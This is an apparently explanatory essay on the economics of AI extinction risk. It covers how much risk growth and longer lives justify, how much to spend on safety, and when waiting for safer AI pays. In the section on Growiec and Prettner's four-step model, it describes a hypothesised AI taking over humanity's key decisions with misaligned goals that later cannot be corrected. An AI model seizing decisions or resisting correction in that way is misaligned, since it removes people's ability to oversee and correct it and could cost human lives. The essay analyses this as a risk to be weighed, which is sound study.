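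Jones himself points out a weakness in exchanging lives for lives. His planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people would disagree, because if a tenth of humanity dies, the survivors can have children and carry on what the dead cared about. The $10 million figure leaves out the value of that continuation, since it comes from what people pay to protect themselves. Including it would lower every limit in the table.

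### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a far lower number. They break the danger into four uncertain steps. First, AI becomes better than people at every economically valuable task. Second, it takes over the most important decisions. Third, its goals may be misaligned with human welfare from the start, in which case people die out. Fourth, if its goals are good at first, they may later turn out to be wrong and impossible to correct, which leads to extinction after a delay. If each step has an even chance, the total risk of extinction is 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19 percent.

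The failures they describe include an AI that doesn't care about people and one whose designers left something vital, such as fresh water, out of the measure of welfare it maximises. Side effects of growth could also build up unnoticed, or the AI could stop working after people came to depend on it. The good outcome, which they call cornucopia, also requires an AI takeover, because they think slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75 percent a year.

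In the baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. A planner should then accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent is above that limit. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the hazard kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build it. The limit on one-off risk is about 45 percent with log utility (γ = 1) and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2.

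Growiec and Prettner get 0.28 percent, although their γ lies between values for which Jones gets 35 and 4.9 percent and they assume much faster growth than he does. Most of the gap comes from the value of a year of life. They set utility at zero when consumption is just enough to survive on, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, bare survival would cost less than a dollar a year. People would already have 99.5 percent of the utility that unlimited consumption could give them, so AI could add almost nothing to it.

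On these assumptions, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million. Using Jones's figure of 6 instead, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Jones's figure is much better supported because it comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who values humanity's survival far above their own could defend a figure higher than 6, but Growiec and Prettner don't make that argument for theirs.

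They also leave out longer lives. They accept that AI might lower the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics, but argue that the danger from AI is probably several orders of magnitude greater. That may be right about extinction, but it doesn't address ordinary deaths from disease, which are the reason for Jones's high limits.

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask what share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the extinction risk. They answer only for log utility, because at a higher γ the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly all consumption. Eliminating a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption. Eliminating a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a 1 percent risk of delayed extinction is worth at least 10 percent.

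At 30 percent growth, people who gave up seven-eighths of all consumption would be back at their original level in about seven years, so even this huge sacrifice amounts to roughly a seven-year delay in getting rich. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. Their numbers support this only if more spending would lower the risk, and they don't estimate by how much it would. Jones's 2025 spending model does include the effect of spending on risk.

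### Growth and medicine without powerful AI

In Jones's first model, growth stops when people switch the AI off. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), an extension of Jones's paper, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year after that. With 10 percent growth under AI, a 1 percent hazard and nearly log utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

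If the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI, faster growth justifies less extinction risk. AI that brings 10 percent growth then adds only 8 points, and extinction is a greater loss because people would have kept getting richer without AI. The change is modest if AI brings 30 percent growth, because 2 percent is a poor substitute for that.

Jones's second model already includes this ordinary growth. Without it, the 4.9 percent limit at γ = 2 would be about 12 percent.

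Houlden also tries a six-month pause that lowers the hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if the value of consumption falls slowly as people get richer, and even then it needs either a low discount rate or the larger cut in the hazard. (Corrected code from August 2025 finds some worthwhile longer pauses that the original calculation missed.)

The same point applies to medicine, though neither Jones nor Houlden discusses it there. Jones's model allows mortality to fall only if the planner takes the gamble. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that research on treatments can continue without superintelligence, and that sick people have a better chance of survival if humanity holds back. This is right if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as the site maintains. But a dying patient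 who put the chance at 10 percent might reasonably want superintelligence sooner.

But the objection lowers the limits. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality, but 50 years later than AI would, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 29 percent to about 20 percent. If the delay were 25 years, the acceptable risk would be about 14 percent.

### One planner choosing for everyone

A model with a single planner leaves out how much people would disagree. By Jones's formula at γ = 2, someone with average American consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice the average only about 0.8 percent. So the poor have the most to gain from faster growth, provided that it reaches them.

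Faster growth might not benefit most people, because they live by selling their labour and AI could do the work instead. If half the population got 10 percent growth and the other half stayed at 2 percent, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 to about 2.5 percent, and the second half would bear that risk without benefiting from the extra growth. Jones replies that an economy growing so fast would have an enormous amount to redistribute, though he leaves open how hard the transition would be. A government that wanted to use his limits to justify taking the risk would first need to commit to sharing the gains.

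In practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the decision. Growiec and Prettner think that such people's careers suggest unusually low risk aversion, and that competition may push them to take even more risk. If they choose as though γ were 1 while most people's γ is 2, then by Jones's figures for growth alone, they will accept risks about seven times as high as most people would.

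Everyone else could also object that they never consented to the risk. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that people who appeal to rights here can hardly avoid hypocrisy, since developing such AI only raises the possibility of people dying. Drivers also impose a risk of death on strangers, but the risk from one driver is tiny, most of those strangers impose similar risks in return, and the law can make a careless driver pay compensation. None of this is true of a company that takes a 4.9 percent chance of killing everyone.

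Requiring every person's consent would be too strict, because one person could then block a medicine that millions want. It is more reasonable to require a decision by public institutions whose leaders people can vote out. Jones's model could inform that decision, but its results don't justify a developer going ahead alone.

### People who are not yet born

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower Jones's limit on acceptable extinction risk. For the case of unlimited consumption at γ = 2, he lowers the discount rate until the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because the future lost to extinction counts for more, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality.

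The second result, which seems to justify recklessness, depends on how the model handles births. Births rise in proportion to population, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point. In another example Jones gives, the number of births is fixed. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount at all would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

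Even the 50 percent figure assumes that people would never live longer without the gamble. If a safer route would bring the same lifespans a few centuries later, waiting would lose a limited number of life-years but avoid risking an endless series of generations. With a fixed number of births, the acceptable risk then approaches zero as the discount rate does. Decker argues that people who care about the number of future lives should favour advanced AI, because it would help humanity spread across the galaxy. That is a reason to build it eventually, but it is a reason to hurry only if waiting would prevent that expansion.

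The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone decides, so it leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 percent for the chance to live 200 years instead of 100 (the philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses life expectancy to set thresholds for launching superintelligence). So the choice of whom to count can matter as much as γ.

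### Gains that arrive late

All these limits assume that the benefits begin at once. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) now doubts that they will, because most production depends on many tasks, and the ones AI can't yet do, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest. For instance, software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so even unlimited software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer.

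Simulations by Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti suggest that output will be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable only some time after 2100, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. In a faster simulation by Jones, every kind of task improves at the pace of computer chips, and growth reaches 13 percent around the middle of the century.

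Weak links delay the benefits but not the harms. As Jones points out, damaging a single link can cause serious harm, and someone could use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

This timing matters a great deal in his second model. If the risk comes now but the 10 percent growth begins only in 50 years, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 4.9 percent to about 0.7 percent. If mortality also halves only after 50 years, the acceptable risk with longer lives falls from 29 percent to about 12 percent, not far above the AI researchers' higher median estimate of 10 percent.

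## How much should a society spend to lower the risk?

Jones's limits on acceptable risk apply to a society that can still decide whether to build powerful AI. If development will go ahead anyway, society must decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones concludes in a 2025 paper that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. For the United States, Gilson puts that at more than $310 billion, which is over 150 times what the main donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. There is a good case for spending much more than these donors do, but Jones's largest figures seem to depend on a mistake about units.

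### Consumption now or survival later

In Jones's model, people live through one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the main case. They spend *x* of their income *y* on reducing the risk and consume the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If they survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*. They choose *x* to maximise

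*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*,

where β discounts the future. They should keep spending until the consumption they lose from one more unit matters as much as the extra chance of survival it buys:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

Here −δ′(*x*) is the fall in the probability of extinction from that unit. Jones rewrites the condition using *s*, the share of income that people spend on safety:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

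The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. This value is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year.

For a lower bound, Jones sets η at 0.01, which means that spending 1 percent more would reduce a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. Multiplying η by the 1 percent risk and by 180 gives 1.8 percent of GDP. Of these three numbers, only the 180 has much evidence to support it. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent by assuming that spending is ten times as effective and the risk is a tenth as large.

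### Sixteen percent of GDP

The full model assumes a relationship between spending and risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and half of it cannot be removed however much is spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, reducing the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The baseline also sets relative risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

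| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
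| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations, and in a third it was zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to lower it. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

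These figures are the same as in the January 2025 draft, but the wording is more cautious. Jones called spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP "likely optimal" in January, but by March had changed this to "could be optimal".

### Ten years of safety for the price of one

The baseline result, that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, fails a simple check. The total is more than one and a half years' GDP. Spending even one year's GDP would cost about $86,000 per person and lower everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 if a life is worth $10 million.

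The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Income in the model covers a ten-year period, while the value of life is measured in single years of consumption. The formula therefore counts the safety gained from ten years of spending, but only one year of the consumption that people give up for it.

When the full cost is counted, each dollar is a tenth as effective, and the lower bound falls from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to about 0.18 percent, or roughly $56 billion. The best spending is then zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent. It would also be zero in roughly five in six of the simulations. Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP would be right if the risk over the decade were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and 8.3 percent would be right if the risk were 5 percent.

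So Jones's claim that selfish people should spend several percent of GDP holds only if the risk in the next decade is much higher than he assumes. (The AI researchers' medians of 5 and 10 percent would be high enough, but they weren't forecasts for a single decade.)

Jones makes a more modest claim in slides from August 2025, and it holds up better: spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.

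On Jones's baseline curve, $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points, and the first billion would do barely more good than the hundredth. In practice, some cheap early measures would probably do much more good than later spending, such as making it harder to steal a dangerous model. How much a society should spend therefore depends mostly on what the first few tens of billions would achieve.

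### What Covid and asteroids reveal about willingness to pay

Jones supports his large figures by comparing AI to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as great, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Using an earlier model, Jones and two colleagues found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent.

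The comparison is good evidence that people will accept large economic losses to avoid deaths, but weak evidence about how much to spend on AI. Jones says there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The pandemic was also short, whereas he proposes spending every year for a decade. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of.

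People who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves more than anyone else, but Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that a country that pays to prevent extinction can't keep the benefit for its own citizens. She suggests asteroid defence as a closer comparison. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it and halved the risk of a strike that wipes out the country within ten years, a reduction of about 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the value Jones uses.

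Chevalier concludes that actual spending on a risk of this kind is far below Jones's benchmarks. A low price for safety suggests underspending only if the government could have bought more at a similar price and didn't. The low price alone doesn't prove that people care little about safety, because anyone would be glad to pay a tenth of what it is worth to them. Chevalier's calculation assumes that more safety was available at a similar price, though she allows that the returns may have been falling.

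### The case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley make a more careful argument for spending on prevention in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to derive a 17 percent risk over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. That would give the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

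They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation goes as follows:

- A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives on average, because a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
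- If the benefits all arrive after ten years and the government discounts them at 7 percent a year, they are worth $646 billion today.

About 80 percent of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, and the other inputs are less conservative, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

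The arithmetic is sound, and most of its inputs lean towards caution. The exception is the 0.1 points, for which they offer a judgement: that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the decade might plausibly go. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points. (Their programme covers three dangers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

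Their argument also supports much less spending on AI than Jones's does. Most of the money would go to protection against pandemics, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On their cautious assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

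Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, have a stronger argument for prevention. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy can't base its policy on this argument. The government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would remove it from office. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety, so the policies it recommends rarely cost them much more than that.

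They also argue that little would be lost by stopping there, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. If citizens also care about future generations, the government can spend what they are willing to give. For example, $5 a year per American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild.

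This sensibly separates what a government may impose from what longtermists must persuade people to support. But an argument from self-interest doesn't guarantee political success either. Chevalier reports that Congress and the president cut spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while maintaining asteroid defence.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that judges each danger separately can end up spending too much, even if every programme passes its own test. Martin and Pindyck (2015) illustrate this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two disasters that are certain to happen unless prevented. Each would halve future consumption, and preventing each costs 35 percent of consumption now and later. People's relative risk aversion is 2, so their welfare is minus the sum of 1/*c* for the two dates.

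| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either disaster on its own is worth 40 percent of consumption and costs 35 percent. Preventing both is worth only 60 percent. The best choice is to prevent just one, because people who have already given up a third of their consumption feel the second sacrifice much more. With more disasters, the best set to prevent may even leave out the one where the benefits of prevention exceed the costs by the most.

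The effect matters only when the programmes are very numerous or large relative to the economy. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of US GDP, so the ordinary test works for them. It would not work for a government that spent 15.8 percent of GDP on AI and then considered spending the same amount on pandemics.

This example leaves out how extinction risks interact. If AI and pandemics each carry an independent 10 percent risk of extinction, removing one raises the chance of survival by 9 points, from 81 to 90 percent. Removing the other then adds 10 points. Removing one risk makes removing the other slightly more valuable because people are more likely to survive to benefit. This is a reason to work on both when budgets are small, but at very large budgets the growing sacrifice required by further spending matters more.

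### What donors spend now

There is no reliable total for AI safety spending because companies and governments don't report theirs in the same way. Philanthropy is easier to count. The funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Many of the bulletin's entries are best guesses, and some grants may be counted twice. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, effective altruist donors, who try to do the most good with their money, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

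For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change.

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy for AI safety, 2025 | about $0.55 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI | up to $1 billion |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, expected in 2026 | about $1.8 billion |
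| Jones's lower bound, with the full cost counted | about $56 billion |
| A third of 1% of US GDP | about $100 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion |
| 1% of US GDP | about $310 billion |

If donors give what they expect to in 2026, they will already exceed the amount Shulman and Thornley allotted to AI. They based that amount on a list of measures they considered affordable, so it isn't an upper limit. But people who cite their chapter to show that the world should spend hundreds of billions on AI safety are claiming more than it supports.

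### Could anyone spend $100 billion well?

The main objection to all these figures is that nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. A commenter on *AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, thought this was missing from the argument. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Jones's paper does include a number for it, but the number is an assumption, and Jones ends the July slides by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of spending. Researchers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from helping to design a virus, but they can't observe how much that changes the probability of extinction.

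Uncertainty about the effect is a poor reason to spend nothing, because the decision should depend on the average effect. If $100 billion has a one in ten chance of lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points and otherwise does nothing, the average reduction is 0.003 percentage points and the spending breaks even. This argument is weaker if some of the work could raise the risk, for instance by making powerful models easier to build.

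Breaking even is also a low standard. If $100 billion lowered the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, it would save about 240,000 lives worldwide on average, at roughly $400,000 each. Another commenter on the same post argued that global health programmes would save far more lives for the money, with near certainty. The commenter is right on these numbers, unless future generations count or safety work does much better than break even. The objection is stronger for a donor who can give anywhere than for a government that already pays millions to save one of its own citizens.

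The field may also be unable to absorb that much money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million, an average of $1.8 million each. Spending $100 billion a year in grants of that size would require more than 55,000 grants. Funding grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2025, so the field can expand, but a jump to $100 billion in a year or two would mostly pay for weaker projects. A government could reasonably start with a few billion dollars a year and increase the budget as it learned what worked.

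Some kinds of prevention don't depend on the supply of safety researchers. A government can buy protective equipment against an engineered virus or accept slower AI development. Jones lists slower development as a possible form of mitigation, along with concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, and Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect development. A slowdown delays income and medical progress, and that loss never appears in a safety budget. Most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was likewise lost activity.

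## When does waiting for safer AI pay?

Slowing AI down is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. People might find out whether a model is dangerous before they commit to it, or researchers might make it less dangerous. How long to wait depends on how fast that happens and how much people lose with each year of delay.

### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard than a reversible one. Building a dam floods a valley for good, while waiting another year keeps both choices open. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping both choices open.

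Suppose a developer is thinking of publishing a model that nobody could later withdraw. Publishing is worth 10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20 percent. On average, publishing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it is better than never publishing. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the value of publishing a safe model from 10 to 9 but reveals whether the model is harmful. The developer can then publish only if the model is safe, which raises the average to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

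The gain from waiting disappears if nobody learns anything during the year, because the developer then faces the same gamble with a value of 1.8 instead of 2. It shrinks if the developer can publish the model, watch what happens and withdraw it with little loss.

### Learning from time or from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

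In their numerical example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. The sectors with the least to lose should switch to the new technology first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the last sector should switch after about 40 years.

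A better technology should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. By the model's formula, the first sectors switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer. In sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, a better technology should spread faster.

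These long waits depend on the assumption that evidence arrives at the same rate however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, and wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to show up before the second.

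Take a benefit of 1 per unit of use, damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and a weight of 0.9 on the second period. A regulator who expects to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If adoption is reversible and full use reveals any harm, the limit rises to about 39 percent, because the first period is also a useful experiment. (The draft has a sign error in its formula for this limit, which would make it 61 percent.)

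If adoption is irreversible, being able to learn from using AI makes optimistic regulators more cautious and some pessimistic ones bolder. At a 20 percent chance of harm, a regulator who expects to learn nothing adopts AI everywhere at once, while one who can learn from use should start with about 68 percent of full adoption. At 28 percent, a regulator who expects to learn nothing doesn't adopt AI at all, while one who can learn from use should start with about 42 percent of full adoption and accept an expected loss in the first period to learn more.

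Which account is right depends on the harm. Laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials, but Gans points out that they can miss effects that depend on how people respond, such as AI's effect on students' motivation. He is mostly concerned with harms of this kind, lost jobs, and misinformation. His argument for early use doesn't extend to extinction, because it requires a regulator who survives the harm and can respond to it. For a model that could kill everyone, the warning would have to come from laboratory tests or a much smaller accident.

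*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, argues that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it. A six-month pause in which nobody designs a better test would therefore delay AI with little benefit.

Regulators can combine the two ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap only as the evidence allows. They prove that the best such cap gives society the best result that can be guaranteed whatever the firm privately knows, even if the firm gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. If the firm learns something alarming and goes slower than the cap allows, society does at least as well.

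Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. They find that taxing harm isn't enough, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each one believes.

### Waiting for the risk to fall

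In these models, waiting mainly provides information. But safety research can also reduce the danger, in which case waiting may be worthwhile even if the size of the danger is already known.

But waiting is also risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause extinction before a safe superintelligence exists to help prevent it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a simple model that Binder published in 2021 to weigh this background hazard against the risk of launching a superintelligence. Under the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard.

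If *h* is the hazard and *a*(*t*) is the chance that a launch at time *t* goes well, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

*e*^(−*ht*) × *a*(*t*).

This is highest when *a*′(*t*)/*a*(*t*) = *h*. If the risk of a failed launch shrinks at a steady rate *r*, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. Humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, reaching that level takes 29 years. Waiting forever is never best under these assumptions, because even a small constant hazard eventually makes extinction certain.

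### Surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations, so he treats ordinary death as the main hazard during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the patient will die without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

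He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

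that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

Bostrom's timing model adds that option. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

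(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is almost Binder's rule, with a death rate of 2.5 percent a year in place of the small hazard of extinction. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the acceptable risk rises from 0.9 percent to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait falls from 29 years to eight months.

The table gives results from Bostrom's formula for other rates of safety progress.

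| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

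An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, so there is no reason to wait longer. The best wait is longest when progress is between these extremes. But an early launch is far more dangerous after slow progress than after fast progress. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a yearly cut of 5 percent, launching on the best date still carries a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

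Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions. Discounting usually favours a longer wait, because most of the gain from a launch lies in distant centuries. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19 to 15 percent and lengthens the wait to 2.6 years when the initial risk is 20 percent.

There is more reason to hurry if life would be better after a launch. If a year of life then were twice as good as one now, the acceptable risk in the same case would rise to 25 percent. However good life became, the acceptable risk would never exceed 34 percent, because people with more to gain also have more reason to make sure they survive the launch. If quality of life improves enough, the effect of discounting reverses and favours launching sooner, since impatient people want the better years sooner.

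People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a relative risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life, which lengthens the waits somewhat. With that figure, someone certain to live another 40 years would still accept an even chance of immediate death for an even chance of living just over 100 more. Bostrom draws the figure from studies of how people value health and length of life, which may be a poor guide to a gamble with everyone's life at once.

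### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety progress may be uneven. Researchers have to practise on weaker AI systems until one capable of becoming superintelligent exists. They can then test that system directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that.

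The table above shows why this favours a short, late pause. While research is halving the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 3 percent. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, any risk below 32 percent is worth taking at once. So the pause should last about as long as the fast progress does, which in many of Bostrom's cases means a few months or years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that it can even be worth hurrying to build the system, because the fast progress can't begin until the system exists.

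He also considers a developer who doesn't know how risky the system is but can test it repeatedly. Each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. This is option value again, and it depends on the developer's willingness to act on a bad result. A few passes also barely distinguish a system with a 10 percent risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 percent risk, which passes eight times in ten.

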